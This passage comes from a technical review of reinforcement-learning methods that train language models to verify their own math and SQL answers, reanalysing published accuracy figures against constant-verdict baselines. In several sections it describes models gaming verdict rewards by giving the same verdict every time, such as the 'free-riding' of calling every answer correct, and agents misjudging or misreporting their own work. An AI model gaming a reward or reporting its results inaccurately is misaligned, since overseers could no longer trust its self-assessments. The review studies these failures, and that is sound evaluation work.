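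The exact-match rule can also understate the model's own performance. A model that gives −1 to a solution with a wrong boxed answer gets no credit, even though it correctly judged that the solution fails. Both effects put RISE at a disadvantage, so its models may beat the constant verdict by more than these figures suggest, and the comparison remains undecided for the smallest model.

The results for each problem set are more informative than the averages. Each cell below gives RISE's verdict accuracy, then the highest accuracy it could have reached on that set by always giving the same verdict.

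| Problem set | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.9 / 54.6 | 81.0 / 64.3 | 83.8 / 74.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 74.4 / 57.5 | 72.5 / 55.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.9 / 80.2 | 73.6 / 73.4 | 65.9 / 63.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.0 / 97.1 | 86.3 / 92.1 | 75.0 / 87.5 |
| Minerva Math | 66.0 / 82.8 | 56.1 / 73.8 | 48.6 / 65.4 |
| Average | 74.5 / 77.4 | 74.3 / 72.2 | 69.2 / 69.4 |

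This is a harder test, because choosing the better constant verdict for each set requires some knowledge of how difficult the set is. A model might have that knowledge. For example, it might recognize an AIME problem by its style and reject whatever solution follows. Even the 7-billion-parameter model does no better than this baseline on average. It does well on MATH-500 and AMC but badly on AIME and Minerva, where its verdicts were right about half the time.

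The MATH-500 row is the strongest evidence that RISE taught the models to tell right solutions from wrong ones. All three models got more than half of these answers right, so always answering "correct" would be right more often than always answering "incorrect". The accuracy of this baseline can be calculated exactly because every right solution has the same true score. The three models beat it by 21, 17 and 9 points.

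### Measures that would settle the matter

Verdict accuracy mixes two abilities, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. If s is the share of right answers the model accepts and e is its error recall, then

verdict accuracy = a · s + (1 − a) · e

When a is small, the total depends mostly on e, so a model can score high while rejecting nearly every right answer. Balanced accuracy, (s + e) / 2, weights the two abilities equally. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 50% on it, whatever the share of right answers.

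Two hypothetical models each mark 100 solutions, of which 25 are right. The first rejects everything. The second accepts 20 of the 25 right solutions and rejects 55 of the 75 wrong ones. Both have a verdict accuracy of 75%, but the first has a balanced accuracy of 50% and the second about 77%. Error recall alone would be misleading, because it is 100% for the first model and only 73% for the second. It needs to be reported with the share of right solutions that the model wrongly rejects.

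Liu and colleagues report neither error recall nor balanced accuracy, but the formula puts limits on both, assuming the markings cover the same solutions as the answer accuracies. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model must have rejected at least 36% of the wrong answers to reach 83.8%, even if it accepted every right one. For the two smaller models, the minimum is 47%. Balanced accuracy is at least 68% for the largest model and 73% for the others, so all three did better than a constant verdict. On AIME, the limits are too wide to be useful. The smallest model's 85.0% could mean a balanced accuracy as low as 44%, which is worse than chance, or as high as 92%.

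The training curves are ambiguous for the same reason. The reward for markings rose faster than the reward for solutions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that models may learn to verify more readily than to solve. But a model that gave every solution the same mark could also produce this gap. If a quarter of its solutions are right and the rest have a wrong boxed answer, a model that always awards −0.5 earns an average of 0.625 per marking and −0.125 per solution.

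Pan and colleagues did observe a nearly constant verdict when they trained the same base models on the same problems. Early on, their models called nearly every answer correct, and the verdict reward rose only because more of the answers were right, which they call free-riding. Later the verdict reward overtook the answer reward, most clearly in the smallest model, and they conclude that the model had been forced to learn to identify its errors. That is possible, but a model that gets fewer than half its answers right can also earn more verdict reward than answer reward by switching to calling every answer incorrect.

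Other developers have tried to remove the incentive by balancing the training data. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in *LaSeR* to judge its solution through the probability it gives to a single token at the end. They weight right and wrong solutions according to how many of each there are in a training step, so that the judgment doesn't lean towards the larger group. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains a separate model to check scientific answers, uses equal numbers of right and wrong examples, because otherwise the model may "rely on label priors instead of reasoning". The RISE paper describes no such balancing.

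The RISE paper prints only one marking in full, in which the 7-billion-parameter model rejects a solution to an AIME geometry problem. The model lists four faults, including a misapplied theorem and a wrongly calculated length, but gives no correct value for any of them. This marking does not resolve the doubt, because a model that had learned to reject AIME solutions without checking them could have written much the same.

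### Voting with the model's own marks

A constant verdict is useless for choosing between several solutions to the same problem, so voting provides a separate test. In ordinary majority voting, the model solves a problem several times and the most common answer wins. Liu and colleagues multiplied each answer's votes by a smoothed average of the marks that the model gave to those solutions. If n solutions give an answer and the model marks c of them correct, the answer's score is

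n · (2 + c) / (n + 4)

The added constants keep an answer's score above zero when the model has rejected every solution that gives it. They also limit the marks' effect. With four solutions, the marks can only break ties, because two votes for a rejected answer score 2 × 2/6 = 0.67 and one vote for an accepted answer scores 1 × 3/5 = 0.60. With eight solutions, an answer with fewer votes can win, as when three rejected votes for 41 score 0.86 and two accepted votes for 33 score 1.33.

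With four solutions per problem, using the marks raised the 7-billion-parameter RISE model's accuracy by 1.9 points over its majority vote, and the 3-billion-parameter model's by 0.2 points. With eight solutions, the larger model reached 49.8%, while the outcome-only model reached 48.3% with the same procedure.

If the model gave every solution the same mark, the answer with the most votes would still win and any ties would remain. Recognizing that a problem is hard wouldn't help either, because all the candidate solutions are to the same problem. The 1.9-point gain is therefore better evidence than the average verdict accuracy that the largest model can tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain of 0.2 points is too small to be much evidence of this ability, even though its verdict accuracy is higher.

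### Fresh solutions and stored ones

RISE has the model mark solutions it has just written, so the solutions change as the model improves. Liu and colleagues compared this with an offline version, which added marking prompts built from the solutions that the outcome-only model wrote at the end of its training. They kept the share of marking data the same. The offline models' verdicts were much less accurate than those of the RISE models, though both solved problems about equally well.

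Liu and colleagues conclude that marking fresh solutions is essential. One explanation is that the model has to learn to recognize its own current mistakes, and another model's mistakes are poor practice. The proportion of right answers may also have mattered, because the stored solutions came from a fully trained model and were probably right more often than those a RISE model writes early in training. The offline models may therefore have learned to mark solutions as correct more often, which would lower their scores on test sets where most answers are wrong. Comparing balanced accuracy, or using stored solutions with the same share of errors as the fresh ones, would separate the two explanations.

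They also varied the number of marking prompts, from none to as many as there were problems. With more marking, verdict accuracy kept rising, while answer accuracy rose, fell slightly and then rose again. If learning to mark were directly improving problem-solving, we might expect answer accuracy to rise more steadily.

### Checks the model wasn't asked to make

RISE rewards verdicts only when they are requested in the prompt. To see whether the training also changed how the models check their work while solving a problem, Liu and colleagues searched ordinary solutions for five words: "verify", "verifying", "recheck", "validate" and "re-evaluate".

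| Model size | Solutions with a checking word, outcome-only | Solutions with a checking word, RISE | Accuracy of those solutions, outcome-only | Accuracy of those solutions, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.75% | 7.80% | 20.3% | 23.6% |
| 3 billion | 7.85% | 8.94% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| 7 billion | 5.45% | 6.50% | 26.7% | 33.2% |

The main text describes rises of 1.09 and 1.05 for the two larger models as substantial but gives no unit. The detailed results show that these are percentage points, so about one more solution in a hundred contains a checking word. The 1.09, for the 3-billion-parameter model, is itself doubtful. That model's frequencies on AMC are identical to its accuracies, 14.29% and 18.18%, and neither corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 320, so someone seems to have copied the wrong figures. Without AMC, the model's average rise is about 0.4 points.

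The accuracy of solutions with checking words rose by 3.3, 1.7 and 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that RISE makes the checks more effective, but the samples are very small. On AMC, the 7-billion-parameter model's percentages correspond to 2 right solutions out of 23 after outcome-only training and 10 out of 26 after RISE. That difference accounts for 6.0 of the 6.5 points, while accuracy on Minerva fell from 35.3% to 28.2%. The smallest model went from 6 right out of 25 on AMC to 6 out of 17, so its accuracy there rose only because fewer solutions with a checking word were wrong.

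These figures also can't show whether a check changed anything, because they measure only the final answer's accuracy. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The outcome-only model answers 222, then checks that this is divisible by 2 and by 3, overlooking that a multiple of 30 must also end in 0. The RISE model answers 2220 and checks both the last digit and the sum of the digits. Its check is better, since the same test would have rejected 222. But the model wrote 2220 before it began checking, so the check only confirmed an answer that was already right.

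## Whether learning to judge answers improves answering

RISE made three small models much better at judging solutions but only slightly better at producing them. Four other methods also train models to judge their own answers, and each offers evidence on whether a better judge becomes a better solver. Such training can separately improve the accuracy of a model's verdicts, the accuracy of its single answers, and its ability to choose among many sampled answers. Only more accurate single answers would show that judging teaches solving, because better verdicts can improve selection even when the sampled answers are no better than before.

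### Rewarding verdicts alone

The most direct test is to reward only the model's verdicts. Chen and colleagues did this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, a February 2026 preprint, using Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems but received no reward for correct ones. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong answers, along with every problem the model had got wrong all eight times. From the rest they picked 128 answers, half right and half wrong, so that giving the same verdict every time would be correct exactly half the time. They then rewarded the model for judging these answers correctly. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model for the same 1,000 steps, rewarding only correct final answers.

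The table shows average accuracy and response length on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge improves answering about as much as learning to answer does. The strength of this result depends on how well the models trained to answer had learned, and there are signs that they hadn't learned much. The largest scored 70.9% on MATH-500, while the model trained to judge scored 74.7%. Yang and colleagues trained the base version of the same model for the same number of steps, as an outcome-only baseline for LaSeR, and it reached 79.9%. The comparison is loose, because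 the training problems differed and Chen and colleagues' answer-trained model did better than Yang and colleagues' baseline on AMC and AIME 2025. But those are also the two sets on which it clearly beat the model trained to judge, by 5.6 and 6.4 points.

The main results leave out the untrained models, but an experiment with majority voting over 32 answers includes the smallest one. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, the one trained to solve problems 54.2%, and the one trained to judge answers 55.2%. Training to judge helped, but the outcome-only training it was compared with had added just two points.

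Learning to judge answers may improve answering partly because it gives the model practice at solving problems. In the paper's notation, the judging prompt contains the problem and the answer but not the reasoning behind it. A model shown only the answer "41" to the problem about multiples of 4 and 6 can hardly look for a faulty step. It has to count again and compare, so rewarding a correct verdict also reinforces the counting. RISE shows the model its whole solution, which the model can check without solving the problem again, and the model's answers improved very little.

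Another experiment gives more direct evidence that training a model to judge teaches it to catch mistakes. Chen and colleagues took solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 turn them into opening steps with planted errors, and asked each model to continue. The model trained to judge recovered and reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model. The model trained to solve problems did barely better than the untrained one.

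Chen and colleagues also credit better judgment for the shorter responses, arguing that the model no longer wastes tokens on empty checks. But outcome-only training may have made the other model's solutions longer, while training on verdicts didn't change their length. We can't tell which explanation is right because the averages don't include the untrained models' length.

In the other direction, training to solve did little to improve judging in the two smaller models. Chen and colleagues had every model judge solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. From the smallest model to the largest, training to solve changed verdict accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge changed it by +16.7, +5.9 and +5.0. In the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the two kinds of training ended less than a point apart, so the asymmetry the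 paper emphasizes was almost absent on this test.

Better verdicts modestly improved answer selection. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge, adding its own verdicts to the 32-way vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500, 1.4 on OlympiadBench and 3.4 on AIME 2025, and made no difference on Minerva. The AIME gain is one problem out of 30. On Minerva, adding verdicts lowered accuracy by 3.6 points for the untrained model and 2.2 points for the model trained to solve, so using a poor judge's verdicts can be less accurate than a plain vote.

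Chen and colleagues then combined the two rewards. Alternating between phases of solving and judging gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three models, which is 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points above training on solving alone. Judging for 400 steps and then solving for 600 gave 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7%. Gains this small need repeated training runs to confirm, but the tables give only one figure per model. Three quarters of the smallest model's 2.5 points come from AMC and the two AIME sets, which have 100 problems between them. The runs being compared also had equal numbers of steps but not equal computation, since a judging step has to generate answers before verdicts.

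### Solving and judging in one run

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues put solving and verifying into the same training batches. Some prompts are problems to solve, and others give the model a problem with a solution it wrote within about the last 60 steps and ask it to verify the solution, ending with "Yes" or "No". Pan and colleagues point out that the verification request comes as a second turn in the conversation, whereas RISE uses a separate prompt.

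A reward of 1 for every true verdict worked badly, because right solutions soon dominated the data. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many of the G solutions to the same problem were right (R) and wrong (W):

| Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes" on a right solution | 2W / G |
| "No" on a wrong solution | 2R / G |
| Any false verdict | 0 |

If six of eight solutions are right, a correct "Yes" earns 0.5 and a correct "No" earns 1.5. Correct verdicts on the six right solutions then earn 3 in total, as do correct verdicts on the two wrong ones, so always saying "Yes" earns no more than always saying "No".

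The group advantage undoes most of this balancing, at least in the published formulas. All eight verdicts in a group concern the same solution, so every true verdict in the group earns the same reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. If six of the eight verdicts are true, each true verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 whether the reward is 0.5 or 1.5. The main remaining effect is to remove the most one-sided problems, because when the solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong, a true verdict earns 0 and the model learns nothing from it. This may be why the new reward produced better verdicts than the plain one in the larger of the two trained models. The weights could still matter a little in that model, because the advantage also depends on their size relative to small penalties for writing code and for giving a verdict without reasoning.

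The larger model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH-500, 87.2% of its verdicts on its own solutions were correct, against 85.2% for GPT-4o judging the same solutions. But the model solves 83.6% of these problems, so it would have scored that much by always saying "Yes". Zhang and colleagues also report an F1 score, which here combines precision and recall for right solutions, so the counts can be calculated from accuracy and F1. Assuming the judged solutions are the same ones that scored 83.6%, the model accepted 414 of 418 right answers but rejected only 22 of 82 wrong ones, an error recall of 27%. GPT-4o rejected 24 of the 82, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rejected 33 while accepting every right answer. The trained model is close to GPT-4o, but all three missed most of the errors.

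The smaller model started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes much longer reasoning. On AIME 2024, 56.7% of its verdicts were correct. It solves 43% of those problems, so a verdict of "No" every time would have been correct about as often.

The next table shows the gain in single answers separately from the gain in selection. Its figures are averages over five problem sets, and the last two columns use 16 sampled answers per problem.

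| Starting model | Single answer, outcome-only | Single answer, both tasks | Majority vote | Vote with the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.0% | 43.8% | 48.3% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.9% | 56.6% | 62.9% | 66.4% |

The smaller model's single answers improved by 3.7 points, the largest gain for mathematics among the four methods. It gained about five points on each of AMC and the two AIME sets, or five more problems out of a combined 100, and 3.6 points on OlympiadBench, or 24 more out of 675. MATH-500 didn't change. The improvement on four sets makes luck less likely, but the baseline may have been a little weak. DeepScaleR, another project's outcome-only model with the same starting point, averages 54.4% on the same tests, and the gain over it would be 2.3 points.

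Chen and colleagues reran the method on their own three models and found no such benefit. Average accuracy changed by +0.9, 0.0 and −1.7 points compared with training to solve. They suspect the solving reward dominates when both tasks share a training step, so they alternated the tasks instead. The method may also work better on models that already write long reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one such model.

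Voting by itself accounts for most of the improvement over a single answer. To add the verdicts, Zhang and colleagues give each sampled answer a weight of

1 + α · s

where s is the probability of "Yes" at the end of the check. They set α to 1 for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller. With 16 samples and α at 0.1, the verdicts can only break ties. An answer with seven votes can score at most 7.7, which is less than any answer with eight.

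That arithmetic gives a rough measure of noise. An α of 0.03 breaks the same ties as 0.1 in the same way, so it would select exactly the same answers from the same samples. Yet Zhang and colleagues report 92.6% on MATH-500 for 0.03 and 93.6% for 0.1. That five-problem difference must come from something other than α, most likely a fresh set of samples. The larger model's gain over majority voting on MATH-500 is 1.2 points, only slightly more than this one-point difference, and its average gain is 0.8. The smaller model's gain of 3.4 points is harder to attribute to noise.

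An external reward model with 8 billion parameters did worse than plain voting when it picked the highest-scoring answer, averaging 45.4% and 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between that model's training data and their models' solutions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the external model because picking the top score doesn't account for how many samples agree. Self-checks also took fairly few tokens, 24% as many as a solution for the larger model and 35% for the smaller.

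### Separate advantages with a weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, a November preprint from Meta, keep the two rewards apart until the end of the calculation. For each problem the model writes n solutions and then one check of each. A solution earns +1 if right, −1 if wrong and −1.5 if it has no valid answer, and a check earns the same amounts for its verdict. The method, called GRPO-Verif, calculates group advantages for the solutions (Aᵢ) and the checks (Bᵢ) separately, then maximizes

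J = (1/n) Σᵢ [ mean(ρ · Aᵢ) + α · mean(ρ′ · Bᵢ) ]

averaged over problems. The first mean runs over the tokens of solution i and the second over the tokens of its check. ρ and ρ′ are probability ratios, comparing the model being updated with the version that wrote the text. α sets how much the checks count.

α multiplies the advantage after the division by the standard deviation, so the division doesn't cancel it. Setting α to 0.2 makes the checks count for a fifth as much as the solutions. A wrong verdict also can't make training discourage a correct solution, as it can in Pan and colleagues' FABSVer, which scores the solution and verdict as one response. FABSVer gives a reward of 1 when both are right, 0.5 when only the solution is, and 0.25 when only the verdict is. If seven of eight responses score 1 and the other scores 0.5, that last response gets an advantage of −2.65, and training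 discourages its correct solution along with its wrong verdict. Pan and colleagues see this coupling as a strength because it pushes the model to improve at both tasks.

The checks in a GRPO-Verif group concern different solutions, so a check's advantage depends partly on which solution it was given. Wang and colleagues call this advantage a "loose estimator". But using different solutions lets even a model that always approves learn to tell right ones from wrong ones. If it approves all eight solutions and three are right, those three approvals get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. When all eight verdicts concern one solution, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, and the model approves every time, every verdict gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

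Wang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B with 6,000 training problems and four test sets.

| Training | Right answers | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 16.2% |
| Outcome-only | 38.4% | 32.9% |
| GRPO-Verif, α = 0.2 | 38.5% | 37.1% |

Single-answer accuracy was essentially unchanged, rising by 0.1 points. The 4.2-point gain in verdict accuracy comes almost entirely from AMC, where it rose from 25% to 40%, or six more problems out of 40. The average gain on the other three sets was 0.7 points. Even after training, the model's verdicts were slightly less accurate than always answering "correct", which would have scored 38.5%.

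The doubling of verdict accuracy under outcome-only training in the table may not reflect better judging, so it doesn't clearly contradict Chen and colleagues. The untrained model scored lower than it would have by always answering "correct" or always answering "incorrect", probably because it often gave no valid verdict. Some of the rise may also be the free-riding that Pan and colleagues saw in their own models. The only ablation removes the verdict term. Wang and colleagues present that term's weight as the thing to study, but they tried only 0.2, so their results don't show whether a larger weight would have produced a better judge or a worse solver.

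### A verdict in one token

LaSeR, from October 2025, omits the written check. After the model finishes its solution, its verdict is a number calculated from the probability it assigns to one particular next token. Yang and colleagues chose a token that is otherwise unused, such as an image-input marker in a text-only task.

Their derivation starts from ordinary reinforcement learning on verdicts. Suppose the model answers with one of two tokens, meaning "correct" and "incorrect", and earns a reward r(z) of 1 if its token z is the true verdict and 0 otherwise. Training usually subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The probabilities that maximize reward minus penalty have a known form:

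π(z) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z) / β) / Z

π is the trained model's probability for the token, π_ref is the reference copy's, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(z) = β · log(π(z) / π_ref(z)) + β · log Z

Z is usually hard to calculate, but here it is almost exactly 1. The reference copy gives the unused token a probability of about e⁻²³, or one in ten billion. With β at 0.1, the reward multiplies that by at most e¹⁰, which still leaves only about two in a million. So log Z is close to zero and drops out. The reference probability hardly varies between solutions either, so a constant c = −23 can replace its logarithm. For the token that means "correct", this leaves the score

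s = β · (log π(z) − c)

For a right solution, r is 1 and the score should be 1, which means a log-probability of −13. For a wrong one, both should be 0, which means −23. The model counts as judging its solution correct if s is above 0.5. LaSeR trains the score with a squared error,

L = w · (s − r)²

and adds this loss to the usual one with a weight of 0.1. The factor w is N/2N₁ for right solutions and N/2N₀ for wrong ones, where N₁ and N₀ are their numbers in the batch and N is the total. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, each right one counts 0.67 and each wrong one counts 2, so both classes contribute 50.

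In practice, LaSeR fits a number to a label instead of rewarding a verdict the model has sampled. The target probability is so small that the fitting barely changes the model's ordinary output. When Yang and colleagues tried to raise the token's probability to 1 for correct solutions, the reward for solving problems fell markedly.

Their F1 score for verdicts is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues use. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right solutions and accuracy on wrong ones, so giving the same verdict every time scores zero and flipping a coin scores 50%. The external reward models in the table judged solutions written by the LaSeR models.

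| Starting model | Outcome-only | LaSeR | Better of two 7B reward models | 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0% | 72.5% | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 79.6% | 77.4% | 80.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8% | 77.6% | 75.9% | 76.8% |

LaSeR provides the strongest evidence of better verdicts among the four methods. After outcome-only training, the models judged their own solutions at or below chance. With LaSeR, the two 7-billion-parameter models roughly matched a reward model ten times their size, though the 3-billion one stayed 5.4 points behind it. The comparison favors LaSeR because its models judge the kind of solution they trained on, with a loss that fixes the cut-off at 0.5, while the external models judge an unfamiliar model's work. Judging their own solutions well therefore doesn't mean that the LaSeR models are good judges in general.

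The effect on single answers is much weaker. In addition to the verdict loss, LaSeR mixes the model's own score into the group advantage for its solutions, with a weight of 0.1. Yang and colleagues also trained without this mixing, so the verdict loss can be assessed on its own.

| Starting model | Outcome-only | Verdict loss only | Full LaSeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.4% | 32.8% |
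| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.1% | 42.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.5% |

Learning to judge answers changed the three models' average accuracy by +1.6, −0.7 and +0.4 points. Qwen2.5-7B gave the best verdicts of the three, but it solved problems slightly less accurately until the second component was added. Yang and colleagues suggest that better calibration helps learning, but changes this small and inconsistent could easily be noise, especially with only two samples per problem on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

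Weighting votes by the score did improve answer selection. It beat plain majority voting on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench and required one extra token per solution.

The verdicts were less reliable outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on general reasoning questions, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model checking the answers. F1 stayed between 65% and 70% during training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Single answers were about as accurate as they were after outcome-only training, though weighted voting still helped. The researchers left out the second component because such noisy scores made performance worse. They suspect that the model was already weaker in these subjects and that the small checking model supplied unreliable labels.

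### Comparing two solutions

The largest reported transfer from judging to answering is in programming. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own solutions. They report that this raised the accuracy of single answers by up to 8.7% over standard reinforcement learning. That is the best case, so the typical gain may be much smaller, but even half of 8.7% would exceed most of the gains in mathematics.

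Models may learn more easily from comparing solutions than from judging them one at a time. A model that sees one plausible solution tends to overrate it, and Singh and colleagues argue that it has no fixed scale for its scores. A second solution provides a reference point, and if the two programs behave differently, at least one must be wrong. Selection also matters more in programming, where a simple majority vote won't work because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Singh and colleagues report selection gains of 7% to 9% over both standard training and joint training on one solution at a time.

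## A database agent paid for predicting its own success (RefGRPO)

Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, found that database agents misjudged their own work even though they could run a query and look at the result before giving a verdict. Seeing the result should make judging easier than it is for a model checking a mathematical answer, which has only the problem and its own working to consult. Zhu proposed a verdict reward called RefGRPO to reduce these misjudgments.

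In the text-to-SQL task, the agent gets a question in ordinary language and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database runs the query and returns a table or an error message. The agent then writes 1 if it thinks the query answered the question and 0 if not. In single-turn tests it stops there. In multi-turn tests it can revise the query and run it again, for up to six turns, and only the last verdict counts. An outcome verifier checks the final query, but the agent never sees the verifier's result.

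The database's reply reveals only some mistakes. An error message shows that the query failed. But a query that counts the customers who bought tea or coffee by adding the two totals runs without error and returns a plausible number, even though it double-counts everyone who bought both. The model that answered 41 in the opening example made the same mistake.

The agents also flagged correct answers as wrong. Before reinforcement learning, 54.3% of the answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged as wrong in multi-turn tests were right. Outcome-only training raised its accuracy from 68.7% to 75.1%, but 44.4% of its flags were still mistaken. That is better than random flagging, which would have been mistaken about 75% of the time.

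### What outcome-only training does to an honest verdict

Zhu traces the problem to the group advantage, which depends only on whether the query was correct. If the agent writes a wrong query and admits it, the whole rollout gets a negative advantage, so training discourages the admission along with the query. Training also reinforces the agent's doubts when they accompany a correct query.

When a query is wrong, outcome-only training discourages an honest "wrong" verdict, but it discourages a false "correct" just as much. The reward doesn't depend on the verdict, so over many samples of the same query the two effects cancel and training favours neither. Verdicts can still drift as the rest of the model changes, but the reward does nothing to make them more accurate. The results fit this reading. The share of mistaken flags barely moved for two 3-billion-parameter models in single-turn tests,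 fell for the 7-billion one in multi-turn tests, and rose from 18.7% to 36.5% for a 3-billion one.

### A tenth of a point for the right verdict

RefGRPO adds a bonus to the outcome reward:

reward = r + α · c

r is 1 for a right query and 0 for a wrong one, and c is 1 if the verdict matches r and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient α is 0.1 for the first two thirds of training and 0 after that. As in RISE, the bonus needs no extra labels.

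With the bonus, a group of four rollouts, one for each combination of answer and verdict, has a mean reward of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.50.

| Query and verdict | Reward, outcome-only | Advantage, outcome-only | Reward, RefGRPO | Advantage, RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, called correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
| Right, called wrong | 1 | +1.00 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, called wrong | 0 | −1.00 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
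| Wrong, called correct | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.09 |

A failed rollout with an honest verdict now does better than one with a dishonest verdict, but its advantage is still −0.90. Zhu writes that honest reflection gets a "positive relative advantage", meaning relative to a dishonest rollout with the same outcome. The agent can learn from that difference of 0.20. Training discourages both verdicts on the wrong query, but it discourages the false one more, so the true one becomes relatively more likely.

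An honest failure, in which the agent correctly predicts that it failed, earns 0.1 and has a positive advantage only if that exceeds the group's mean. Zhu sampled eight rollouts per question, and a single success lifts the mean to at least 0.125, so this can happen only when all eight fail. The verdicts then supply the whole training signal, as they also do when all eight succeed and the agent doubts one of its answers. The second case was probably more common, since the untrained models already got more than half of the test questions right. If so, the bonus more often taught the agents to stop doubting right answers than to start doubting wrong ones. The 0.1 bonus is also too small to make deliberate failure worthwhile, because even a success that the agent misjudges earns 1.

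If all eight verdicts are the same, the bonus has no effect. For example, when the agent calls every query correct, only the queries that are actually correct get the bonus, so the rewards are 1.1 and 0 instead of 1 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between these two sets of rewards. The bonus will therefore do little to further train an agent that has nearly stopped flagging errors.

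### More accurate answers, fewer mistaken flags

Zhu trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models and one Llama model with six passes over 4,660 problems. He tested them on four versions of Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark, and on the development set of BIRD, where all the models scored lower. The outcome-only models had the same training without the bonus, so this comparison is cleaner than Wang's, which used a borrowed baseline. Each cell below shows the average over the five tests, first for the outcome-only model and then for RefGRPO.

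| Model and setting | Right answers | True verdicts | Lead over always saying "correct" | Flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, single-turn | 62.9% / 64.0% | 74.5% / 76.0% | 11.6 / 12.0 | 30.9% / 23.5% |
| Qwen 3B, single-turn | 69.4% / 70.2% | 76.6% / 79.7% | 7.2 / 9.5 | 23.7% / 1.3% |
| Qwen 3B, multi-turn | 72.5% / 72.9% | 75.8% / 76.3% | 3.3 / 3.4 | 36.5% / 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, multi-turn | 75.1% / 76.5% | 76.2% / 77.8% | 1.1 / 1.3 | 44.4% / 7.7% |

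The accuracy gains range from 0.4 to 1.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter model had the largest and most consistent gain, improving on each of the five tests by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Zhu gives one figure for each model and test, so it's hard to say how much of the smaller gains is noise.

The fourth column compares the verdicts with the constant-verdict baseline, which here means approving every answer, so it equals the answer accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model's verdict accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but it would have risen by 1.4 points if the model had approved everything, because its answers improved. Only the Qwen model in single-turn tests clearly increased its margin over the baseline.

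Zhu makes this subtraction when comparing the 7-billion-parameter model with two specialist SQL models of the same size. RefGRPO scores 1.3 points above the baseline, SQL-R1 scores 0.2 above it, and OmniSQL scores 1.0 below it. The comparison omits Zhu's own outcome-only model, which scores 1.1 points above the baseline and would have ranked second, 0.2 points behind RefGRPO.

The paper's main measure is the Chow score, which gives the agent 1 for a right answer that it calls correct, 0.1 for any answer that it flags, and 0 for a wrong answer that it calls correct. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with outcome-only training and 76.5% with RefGRPO. An agent that flags nothing scores its plain accuracy, which for the RefGRPO model is also 76.5%, so that model's flags added nothing to its score. The outcome-only model would have gained 2.1 of the 3.5 points by never flagging an answer.

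### How many errors the agent catches

The share of mistaken flags doesn't show how many errors the agent misses. Zhu reports error recall for only one model in single-turn tests, but readers can estimate it for the others. Compared with an agent that flags nothing, each justified flag adds a true verdict and each mistaken flag removes one, so

verdict accuracy − answer accuracy = f · (1 − 2u)

where f is the share of answers flagged and u the share of flags that are mistaken. For the 7-billion-parameter RefGRPO model, the left side is 1.3 points and u is 7.7%, so f is about 1.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 235 are wrong. The agent flags about 15, of which 14 really are wrong, and approves the other 221 errors. Its error recall is roughly 6%.

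The same arithmetic gives about 13% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in multi-turn tests and 32% in single-turn tests. These are approximations, because they combine rates already averaged over five tests of differing difficulty. The detailed results allow a better estimate for each test separately:

f = (1 − a − o) / (1 − o − u)

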